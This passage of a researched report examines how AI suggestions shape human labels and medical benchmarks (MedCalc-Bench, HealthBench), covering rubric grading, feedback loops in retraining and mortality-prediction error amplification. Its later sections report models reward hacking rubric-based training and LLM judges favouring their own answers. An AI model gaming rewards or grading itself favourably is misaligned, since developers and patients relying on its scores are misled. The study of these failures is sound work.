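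A majority vote works well against errors that most reviewers notice, but it can approve more of the errors that most reviewers miss than a single reviewer would. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct value of every figure. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. If five people checked each figure independently at these rates, a majority would approve about 4% of the figures with spelling errors and 82% of the figures with errors that required understanding the rules.

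Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so workers may have missed some errors because the rules were difficult. Workers who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. The researchers also warn that earlier studies may have overestimated the quality of reviewed labels because they relied on agreement between people who had seen the same draft labels.

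A study of eye photographs helps trace the source of such agreement. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) had three senior specialists outline signs of diabetic eye disease by hand on 51 images. On average, two specialists both marked only 16% of the pixels that either of them marked. One of the three and two junior colleagues then corrected maps that an AI model had drawn for 16 of the images, and the overlap rose to 71%.

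The comparison is imperfect because the annotators changed. About 90% of the lesions in the finished maps came from the model, and the annotators changed the outlines of only four of these. They agreed far less on which lesions to add or delete. No two annotators added the same lesion, and only 9 of the 37 deleted lesions were deleted by more than one annotator. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to good initial maps. They may be right, but three people leaving the same outline alone is weak evidence that the outline is correct.

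Shared drafts do not always increase agreement. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists extracted facts such as tumour grade from written reports by correcting a language model's draft. They also annotated 196 of the 893 reports without the draft. The average difference in agreement between the two conditions was only 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the median difference was zero. These facts are usually written in the report, so a suggestion has less room to influence the annotator than in a conversation about why someone got vaccinated. The pathologists may also have remembered some answers, since they saw the same reports in both conditions.

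### Could the assisted labels be better?

GPT-4's higher score could partly reflect better labels. A crowdworker with 20 tags to consider can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The unassisted workers were not a strong standard either, because agreement among them was low to moderate. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire similarly writes that people who grade long answers without help interpret the grading criteria differently and overlook relevant information.

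AI help can raise accuracy and agreement together. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 clinical research staff searched patients' notes for harmful immune reactions, with and without an AI system, in random order. With the system, they were more accurate, agreed with each other more, and took a median of 242 seconds per note instead of 428. Pathologists in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also agreed with each other more when they had AI help, with average kappa between pairs rising from 0.62 to 0.74. Higher agreement could reflect either better judgement or more copying, because trained experts also follow wrong suggestions, as the mammography study found.

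The scores in the tagging experiment also fit both explanations. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's tags with Llama's and found an average F1 of 0.62. Suppose there is one correct set of tags, each model matches it with a precision and recall of 0.79, and their mistakes are unrelated. The models would then share about 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62 of their tags, as observed. This is rough arithmetic on averages, but it shows that the models' disagreement alone does not rule out the better-labels explanation. Each model would also score highly against its own group of workers if those workers copied most of what they saw.

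A more informative test would compare the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those who saw Llama's. If both lists reminded workers of the correct tags, the two groups should agree closely even where the models differed, but if workers mostly copied, the groups should disagree in the same places as the models. Without such a comparison or an independent standard, the correct score could be anywhere from about 0.47 to about 0.79.

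The annotators were also crowdworkers doing a subjective task, where several answers may be defensible. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that domain experts, or people with ties to the community, might be more willing to reject suggestions. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect its physicians' ratings to shift by the same amount. But a shift would also be hard to interpret there, because recommendations for knee patients often have no agreed right answer.

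### Knee X-rays scored against two standards

A model can share errors with an answer key even if nobody used the model to make the key. This can happen when developers train the model on labels from a public collection of images and then test people on other images from the same collection. Suppose the collection labels 10 of 100 arthritic knees as healthy, and a model trained on similar labels makes the same mistake on 8 of them. A student who recognises the arthritis in all 8 but then defers to the model scores 8 percentage points higher against the collection's labels, even though the student's real accuracy falls by 8 points.

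Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of answer key matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. The students did this once alone and once with an AI classifier, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they recorded their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had trained the classifier on labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays, and they chose the 50 images so that the classifier would disagree with those labels on 15.

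The students' accuracy against the repository labels rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it, a gain of 4.9 points (p = 0.002). Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the same images without seeing the repository labels or the classifier's answers. This panel placed 23 of the 50 images in an indeterminate grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% against the panel's grades without AI and 80.8% with it, a gain of 2.4 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). These higher percentages don't mean that the students were particularly skilled, because the panel considered 21 of the 27 knees arthritic, and calling every knee arthritic would have scored 77.8%.

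The evidence does not support shared errors as the explanation for the larger gain on the repository labels. The panel found arthritis in five knees that the repository had labelled healthy. The classifier had also called two of them healthy, but it had correctly flagged the other three. A classifier that had copied the repository's mistakes would have agreed with the repository even on images where the panel's label differed. This classifier agreed with the repository on 61% of those images, compared with 82% of the rest.

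The gain came mostly from the images that the panel could not classify. Against the repository labels, seeing the classifier's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 indeterminate images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. The gain on the 27 was not significant in the main model even with the repository labels, so the smaller effect there came mainly from leaving out the indeterminate images. But this does not fully explain the result. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, the benefit almost disappeared if they counted the indeterminate ones as healthy, and was small and non-significant if they counted them as arthritic.

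The classifier may plausibly have learned the repository's cutoff between healthy and arthritic knees and moved the students' judgments towards it. This would help someone reproduce the repository's labels, but it would help them recognise arthritis only if the cutoff is in the right place. The panel's grades are not reliable enough to settle that. Before their discussion, the three readers had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on healthy versus arthritic. They also reached their final grades by discussion without a fixed rule, so images with identical initial ratings sometimes received different final grades.

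The number of disputed images partly reflects how the researchers selected images for the study. They excluded images that the repository placed in the indeterminate grade, so every image that the panel placed there counted as a disagreement. The panel also graded knees as somewhat more diseased on average than the repository did, which could be due to stricter readers as easily as to repository errors.

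The AI may still have helped the students, despite the non-significant result. On the panel's labels, the estimated odds ratio for a correct answer with AI was 1.16, and its 95% confidence interval (0.93 to 1.45) includes the 1.23 estimated from the repository labels. A test comparing each student's overall accuracy in the two sessions found a significant benefit on the panel's labels (p = 0.037). The study supports the claim that the measured benefit depends on the answer key, but not the claim that the panel's smaller estimate is correct.

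Another reading of the same X-ray may not be an independent check, because readers and models can both miss what the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI for finding inflammation around the roots of teeth. Of these, 33 used a human reading of the same image as the reference, and only 8 used a reference independent of the image. The review cites a study of human cadaver jaws in which readers using a single digital X-ray detected 27% of the disease confirmed by examining the tissue. An AI system that copied those readers exactly would score perfectly against their labels but miss 73% of the confirmed disease.

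## Medical benchmarks made with AI help

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key or marking scheme, which developers use to compare models. Mistakes in a benchmark have wider effects than mistakes in one hospital's labels, because every developer who uses the benchmark scores models against the same wrong answers. Some developers also use benchmark answers as rewards in training, which teaches a model to repeat the mistakes. AI had different roles in two widely used medical benchmarks. GPT-4 helped produce the answer key for MedCalc-Bench, while GPT-4.1 marks responses in HealthBench using a scheme that physicians wrote.

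### An answer key computed from GPT-4's readings

Doctors use simple calculators to turn facts about a patient into a number, such as a stroke risk or an estimate of kidney function. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can do this from a written patient note. GPT-3.5 picked notes that suited each of 55 calculators, and GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results. Medical professionals then checked and corrected the values, and a script for each calculator computed the answer. Twenty-one calculators had no usable notes, so the team made up 20 for each, using templates or having clinicians write them. The test set has 1,047 cases.

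*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited this test set in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each label against the note, the extracted values and the scoring rule, which it could look up on the web. The researchers ran it five times and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it, as they did for 279 labels (26.6%).

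Some of the errors came from GPT-4, which in one case apparently confused albumin with haemoglobin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. Others had different causes. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one feature twice. Another case required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's was low. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) separately reports finding and fixing more than 20 errors in the calculators' code.

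In the second phase, the researchers had Gemini work out the answers again from only the note and the question, hiding the old label so that it couldn't influence the result. They accepted a new label only if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. Of the 887 cases that met this standard, 220 had a new label that differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66 Gemini labeled the question as having no computable answer. Together these two groups make up 27.3% of the test set, so Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are likely to be wrong or incomputable.

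In the third phase, three physicians who co-wrote the audit calculated answers for 50 cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the old label in 10 cases (20%, 95% confidence interval 11 to 33) and the new one in 37 (74%, 60 to 84). The researchers chose these 50 cases from those where the two labels disagreed most, so the old labels are far more accurate than 20% across the whole test set. Only one physician reviewed each case, so the audit can't show how often a second physician would have disagreed.

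The claim of "at least 27%" is a little too strong. The figure includes every case in which Gemini gave a clearly different answer, even though the old label matched the physicians' answer in a fifth of the cases they checked. But it also leaves out 160 cases in which Gemini's runs gave conflicting answers, and those were probably hard to label correctly in the first place. The similar results of the first two phases add less support than they seem to, because the same model could misread a scoring rule the same way both times.

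The professionals who checked GPT-4's values for Khandekar and colleagues were in much the same position as annotators who review a model's labels. Anchoring may explain why they missed some errors. To find out, researchers would need to compare the checked values with values that professionals had extracted from scratch. Even a perfect check of the values would not have revealed a faulty script.

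### Correct answers that lowered newer models' scores

When people write an answer key with a model's suggestions in view, that model's score can rise, as GPT-4's did in the tagging experiment. MedCalc-Bench's old labels instead lowered the scores of newer models. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 cases, and the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels. Such models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected labels. For example, a model that reads the haemoglobin value correctly loses the point if the key contains GPT-4's misreading.

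The direction of the error depends on whether the tested model makes the same mistakes as the key. Let $w$ be the share of cases with a wrong label. Among those cases, let $c$ be the share that the model answers correctly and $s$ the share in which it repeats the key's mistake. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = w\,(s - c).$$

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 labels are wrong. A strong model answers 27 of those 30 cases correctly and matches the wrong label in one, so its score is 26 points too low. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 answers 5 correctly and matches the wrong label in 20, so its score is 15 points too high. A developer who compares the two models by score could easily pick the worse one.

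The gap of 16 to 23 points may be too large. Gemini produced almost all of the corrected labels using web search and code execution, and the four models had the same tools. If the models misread a scoring rule the same way Gemini did, they would score too highly against its labels. The physicians' answers avoid this problem but cover only 50 cases.

Training on the old, flawed labels also improved a model much less than training on the new ones. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases with the same settings. One copy earned rewards for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, both agreed with the physicians on 28% of the 50 contested cases. Late in training, agreement averaged 38.4% for the copy with the old labels and 51.9% for the copy with the new labels, a difference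 of 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6).

The 50 cases exaggerate the difference because the researchers picked them for their conflicting labels. On all 887 cases the gap was 8.7 points, but those cases were also scored against Gemini's labels, which favours the copy trained on them. On three other test sets the gap was only about 1 point. The confidence interval for the 13.5-point difference is probably too narrow, because it seems to reflect only variation between checkpoints late in training. A different 50 cases or a second training run could have given a noticeably different result.

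### Physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1's marks

For HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, physicians wrote down what a good answer should contain, because most medical advice has no answer that a script can compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) gives two examples of these criteria. An answer gains 7 points if it says that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

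Each conversation has its own rubric of such criteria. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}\right).$$

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through the case of a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding into a joint despite treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving the dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the answer doesn't direct the user to emergency help. An answer that recommends fluids but omits the dose and the call for help gets 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which becomes a score of 0.

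Arora and colleagues checked the grader against physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites their result as a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' gradings and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

Physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them had graded, so matching that standard is less impressive than it sounds. Borgohain and Mariathas traced only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, and most of the variation was specific to the case. Such scattered disagreement largely cancels out over thousands of verdicts, but a single grader's consistent bias does not. The physicians' verdicts also covered only 34 general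 criteria that recur across conversations, so they don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

### Physicians who could see a model's answer

OpenAI also had physicians answer HealthBench conversations, with and without a model's answers in view. The Decoder reports that those who worked without AI scored lowest. Physicians who could use and edit answers from September 2024 models improved on them, as National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) also reports. Arora and colleagues found no such improvement when physicians had answers from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

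Physicians still had plenty of room to improve the newer answers under the rubrics. OpenAI's scores rose quickly, from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3, but a score of 0.60 still misses 40% of the points. This weakens the simplest interpretation, that the newer answers were good enough that physicians had little to add. Some of the missing points may have been hard to find, since one physician can't easily guess what another wanted to see when writing a rubric.

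Anchoring is another possibility. A physician who reads a fluent, detailed answer may change a few words and accept the rest, including its omissions and errors. Anchoring alone doesn't easily explain why the physicians improved the 2024 answers, unless their weaknesses were easier to notice. That is plausible, because the crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures also caught obvious errors far more often than subtle ones. But anchoring can't explain why the physicians without a draft did worst.

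The scoring might explain that result better, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion and clinicians write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model output. OpenAI later introduced a length correction for scores, which can make a large difference. On the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, figures in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) show GPT-5.6 Sol rising from 38.6 to 41.2 after the correction. KMed-31B scores 25.3 after it, but its answer lengths imply an uncorrected score of about 42, so the correction reversed the order of the two models. Without any correction, a physician who answers correctly in three sentences could lose many points.

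GPT-4.1 may also have favoured answers from its own family of models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to 620 clinicians' questions, without telling them which model wrote each answer. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. Breaking the judgement into separate criteria reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that GPT-5 gave its own HealthBench answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Llama models showed no such preference, and the study did not test GPT-4.1. It also had no physicians' verdicts on these answers, so it used a majority vote of other models as its standard.

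Length bias and self-preference would mainly lower the scores of physicians who wrote their own answers. Physicians who edited a model's answer could keep most of its text and style, so these biases explain less of why they failed to improve the April 2025 answers.

### Dangerous errors that leave the score unchanged

A physician may have improved a model's answer in a way the rubric doesn't detect. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rubrics detect medical errors. The researchers took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. They then scored both versions with the same rubric and grader. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

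The most common result was a tie. In one example, a hundredfold dosing error barely changed the score. Counting ties as half, the original answer won about 60% of the comparisons on HealthBench, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds could change a patient's care, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected worst. A physician writing a rubric can anticipate that an answer might fail to send someone to hospital, but can't anticipate every wrong number it might contain.

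Farrow and colleagues rescored part of the HealthBench material with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties remained the most common result with both, so the grader was not the main cause of the ties. A separate check that looked up each claim on the web found most of the errors in the tied cases. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody had verified whether those claims were true.

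The inserted errors may differ from models' own errors, but they suggest a reading of OpenAI's experiment that is quite favourable to the physicians. If a physician corrected a dose in o3's answer and changed nothing else, the patient would be safer, but the HealthBench score would probably stay the same. An unchanged score could therefore mean that the physician found nothing to correct, overlooked an error, or corrected an error that no criterion mentions.

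### The physicians' score on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional has a second set of physicians' answers. It contains 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and its standard score includes the length correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the product for medical professionals. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists the scores of general models as 48.1 for GPT-5.4 outside ChatGPT for Clinicians, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

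The physicians wrote these answers themselves, so anchoring on a draft is unlikely to explain the gap. If anything, the choice of cases puts the models at a disadvantage. About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. By November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8 in the KMed report after the length correction, both without extended reasoning. General models have therefore caught up with the specialised version from the spring.

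This makes it more likely that the models' lead is real, though its size is uncertain. Becker's Physician Leadership points out that OpenAI built the test and scored its own models on it. A self-preference of 4 points, like the one Pombal and colleagues measured for GPT-5, would account for almost all of the 4.4-point gap between the physicians and the general GPT-5.4, but only about a quarter of the 15.3-point gap between the physicians and the clinicians' version.

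The rubrics are another reason for caution. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, while the original HealthBench has more than eleven. Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench Professional's scores separated sound answers from altered ones hardly better than chance. A 15-point lead means the model's answers met more of the criteria, but the score would barely show whether they contained more or fewer wrong doses than the physicians' answers.

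### Data that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could test for anchoring by planting errors in the April 2025 answers before physicians edit them. If physicians had little to add because the answers were good, they should catch most of the errors. If they were anchored, they should leave many uncorrected, and leave more than physicians who write their own answer before seeing the model's. Researchers would have to count the remaining errors directly, because rubric scores might not reflect them.

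Detecting a grader's preference for style requires a different test. An editor could rewrite the physicians' answers to match the length and format of a model's answer without adding any medical content, then have GPT-4.1 grade both versions. Any rise in the score would come from presentation. Physicians and models from other families could grade the same texts to show how much the result depends on GPT-4.1.

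Other physicians could look for improvements that the rubric misses by comparing each edited answer with the original, without knowing which is which. They should check the doses and thresholds against a reference, because a quick judgment would again favor fluent text. If they usually preferred the edited version while the rubric scored the two equally, the flat score in OpenAI's experiment would be weak evidence that physicians no longer add anything.

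All of these tests would still rely on physicians' opinions or on written guidance. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object to this practice more generally. They reviewed the data behind recent medical models and found that only models trained on sequences of events in health records, not language models, had learned from what happened to patients after treatment. They argue that when human opinion is the standard, it is hard even to recognise a model that is better than the experts. For example, a model that was right where most physicians are wrong would lose points on a rubric those physicians wrote.

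### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. OpenAI says that it turns physicians' feedback into rubrics, and academic groups train on HealthBench itself. The 2026 paper *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* used 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. In this kind of training, the physicians' criteria replace the comparisons that train an ordinary reward model. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, because a developer can read what earns points, but anything the rubric leaves out has no effect on the reward.

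*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used rubric rewards to train small models for medical consultation. The models' coverage of the required content rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of their answers fell by 28 points, to less than half the starting level. Two AI judges then compared pairs of answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of the pairs, and the other did in nearly all of them.

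*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar reversal with stronger graders. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The paper attributes this to answers gaining more from completeness than they lost from wordiness, irrelevance and drifting from the facts.

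The judges in these comparisons were AI models, so physicians might have disagreed with them. But the judges' known biases don't easily explain the result. Ansari and colleagues cite work in which AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. A preference for length should have helped the trained models, which wrote longer answers.

All of this can happen even if physicians haven't seen a model's answer. If physicians at the hospital with the knee patients wrote criteria for good rehabilitation advice before reading any recommendations, their criteria would be free of anchoring. The adviser could still learn to mention every item in the criteria while recommending the wrong programme, unless one of the criteria addressed the choice of programme.

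## Retraining on judgements the model has shaped

A hospital that trains an adviser on its physicians' judgements will want to update it as guidelines and patients change. The physicians' most recent decisions are the obvious data for this and cost almost nothing to collect, but the physicians made them with the adviser's recommendations in front of them. Retraining on these decisions will therefore remove the adviser's mistakes that the physicians corrected but preserve those they accepted.

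### A firm that never learns the right answers

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) describe this process mathematically in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. A firm employs experts who solve problems with a model's help. Each problem $X$, such as a patient's symptoms, has a correct answer $Y^*$, but the firm never learns it because establishing it would cost too much. In round $t$, the experts see the model's suggestions $Y_{M_t}$ and submit their own answers $Y_{H_t}$. The firm then trains the next model to match those answers and judges it by how well it matches them.

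In the school example from the first section, predictions changed how many pupils graduated. Here the model changes only the quality of the answers that the firm uses in place of the patient's true diagnosis, which stays the same.

To track that quality, Sühr and colleagues define a utility $U(X,Y)$, which is higher the closer an answer is to $Y^*$. The **collaborative characteristic function** gives the quality of the experts' answers when they work with a given model $M$:

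$$\Delta_U\big(U(X,Y_M),M\big)=\mathbb{E}_H\left[U\big(X,H(X,Y_M)\big)\right]=U(X,Y_M)+\delta_M.$$

$H(X,Y_M)$ is the answer an expert submits after seeing the suggestion. $\delta_M$ is how much the experts improve on the model, and it is negative if they make the answers worse. The function depends on the model as well as on its quality, because experts may catch one model's mistakes more easily than another's. The firm can't calculate any of this, since $U$ requires the correct answers.

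Sühr and colleagues assume perfect learning, meaning that each new model reproduces the previous round's answers exactly. Each new model therefore starts at the quality the experts reached in the round before. The next model is better if $\delta_M$ is positive and worse if it is negative.

### Two paths to full agreement

Suppose the hospital with the knee patients tests its adviser on 100 typical cases, each with one right programme. The first model gets 60 right. Physicians can recognise 30 of its 40 mistakes, and in each round they correct half of the recognisable mistakes that remain. They never notice the other 10. If $u$ is the number of cases the model gets right, the characteristic function is $\Delta(u) = u + (90-u)/2$.

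At another hospital, the first model gets 80 cases right, but in 20 of those the right recommendation looks wrong to most physicians, perhaps because it sends a frail patient to the intensive programme. In each round, the physicians overrule half of the remaining right recommendations that look wrong to them, and they never notice the 20 mistakes the model started with. Now $\Delta(u) = u - (u-60)/2$.

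| Round | First hospital: model's right answers | First hospital: answers changed | Second hospital: model's right answers | Second hospital: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 15 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 7.5 | 70 | 5 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 3.75 | 65 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 86.25 | 1.9 | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 90 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The hospitals can see only how many answers their physicians change. That number halves every round at both, so both could report that their physicians object to the adviser less and less, even though the second hospital began with the better model and ends with the worse one.

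Both paths end in complete agreement because the next model changes only if a physician changes an answer. Once physicians leave every answer alone, retraining produces the same model, and any wrong answers they have accepted stay in it permanently. Sühr and colleagues, however, define a stable point as one where average quality stops changing, so physicians could still be correcting some answers and making as many others wrong. Even then, the firm's own measure gives a perfect score, because it compares the new model with the judgements that model has just copied.

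Sühr and colleagues prove that a path must settle if experts never make any model's answers worse. Quality then can't fall from one round to the next, has a maximum, and can change only in steps above some minimum size, so it eventually stops rising. The same argument in reverse shows that a path must also settle if experts never improve on any model's answers. In practice, experts may improve weak models' answers and worsen strong models' answers, or the other way round. There can then be several stable points, and the one the firm reaches may depend on which model it deployed first.

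Perfect learning is a strong assumption, and Sühr and colleagues don't expect it to hold in the real world. If physicians add three points of quality in a round but the new model loses five in copying them, the new model is worse than the old one, even though the physicians improved on the old one. Imperfect learning can also help, because a model trained on many physicians' answers may average out their individual mistakes and perform better than the typical physician.

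### The knapsack experiment

To estimate a characteristic function, researchers need a task where they know the right answers and the participants don't. Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem. Participants chose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. This is hard for people, but a computer can find the best possible value, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of it. Picking items at random until the bag is full scores about 60%.

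The study had 1,408 participants from the UK, of whom 1,289 remained in the analysis. They had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

Participants without suggestions scored 90.9%. Those who saw the weakest model's suggestions scored 89.4%, far above the model's own score. The 1.5-point gap between the two groups was not significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.147), but it was in a regression that adjusted for time spent. Participants who saw the best model's suggestions scored 92.6%, only about half a point above that model's own score (p = 0.46).

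Participants followed the suggestions more often as the models got better, but those who departed from a good suggestion were much more likely to submit something worse. The screen showed the value of both solutions, so they could have submitted the one with the higher value. If everyone had done so, the whole characteristic function would have been higher, most of all for the best models.

Paying people more for better answers made no detectable difference. Participants without a bonus averaged 89.7%, and those who earned 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% averaged between 88.6% and 90%. Sühr and colleagues varied the bonus only for people working without suggestions. They infer that a bonus would not have changed how people used the suggestions either. That may be right, but it remains untested.

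According to the estimated function, a firm could deploy a model that scores 72%, keep retraining it on its users' answers, and eventually reach about 92% of the maximum value. The first retraining would bring the model to 89.4%. This is encouraging because the firm would start far below unaided human performance and end slightly above it.

But nobody retrained a model on the participants' answers. The researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions because this was cheaper than running the study in successive rounds. Models trained this way may make different mistakes from models trained on people's answers. The estimate of 92% is also the score of the best model they tested. They call it a stable point because people's half-point improvement on that model was not significant, but they have no data on what people do with a better model. When they counted how often participants found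 the best possible solution, people improved significantly on all six models, and no stable point appeared in the range tested.

The Cologne mammography study allows a rough comparison with a medical task. The simulated AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, and after that it was right 70% of the time. Weighting the radiologists' accuracy on right and wrong suggestions by that rate gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and about 71% for very experienced ones. If the AI learned perfectly from their judgements, one round of retraining would make it worse with the first group and marginally better with the second.

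A developer would probably train on the most common answer among several readers, which changes the result. If every mammogram resembled the average one, most inexperienced readers would be right exactly when the AI was right. The new model would again be right about 70% of the time and would probably repeat the original model's mistakes.

### False alarms that come true in the records

Retraining on patient outcomes may not avoid this problem, because the model's mistakes can affect those records too. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Their main example is a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts death for a patient who could survive, the doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The next model then learns from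 a record that shows a correct prediction.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever the doctors do. The model flags 60 of them, along with 20% of the other 900, producing 180 false alarms. In the worst case, all 180 die after the doctors withdraw treatment. The hospital then records 280 deaths, 240 of which the model predicted. The model appears to have flagged 86% of deaths with no false alarms, although it flagged only 60% of the patients who would have died anyway, and three quarters of its warnings were wrong.

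Adam and colleagues simulated this worst case on about 31,000 real records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998, updated them every year on records with each false alarm relabelled as a death, and tested them on the following year's patients. The models deteriorated, and they did so more when the first model raised more false alarms. With an initial false-positive rate of 20%, large neural networks declined much more than logistic regression because they had enough capacity to learn the false labels. Without the feedback, the largest network was the better model once it had enough data, so a developer who tested the models that way could easily choose the one that would deteriorate faster.

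The alarm threshold also mattered. The threshold that gave the best initial F1 score produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. A more cautious threshold, which produced false alarms for 9%, gave better average performance in the long run.

The worst case assumes that doctors follow every recommendation and that every false alarm kills the patient, which no hospital would come close to. It also leaves out warnings that help doctors save patients. When only half of the false alarms, chosen at random, became deaths, the model degraded less than one with half as many false alarms, all of which became deaths. Random corrections remove some of the model's most confident mistakes, while a more cautious threshold removes only borderline ones. But doctors who defer to confident predictions don't correct mistakes at random, so this result may be too optimistic for a real ward.

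Standard methods for finding mislabelled data were of little help. On a dataset of credit risks, none of the three methods tested did better than chance at finding the labels the model had corrupted. Leaving every patient the model had flagged out of the next round of training, a much cruder approach, worked best on the hospital data. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, similarly but more tentatively suggests that, for a model in clinical use, removing outcomes the model may have affected could reduce the contamination. The drawback of excluding flagged patients is that the model can no longer learn from those it rated most at risk.

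An earlier paper by Adam and colleagues, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), found that the AUC is misleading for comparing deployed models in such a loop, and that the false-positive rate detects the problem more reliably. But a hospital needs clean labels to use the false-positive rate this way. In the example with 1,000 patients, the rate calculated from the hospital's own records is zero.

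### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

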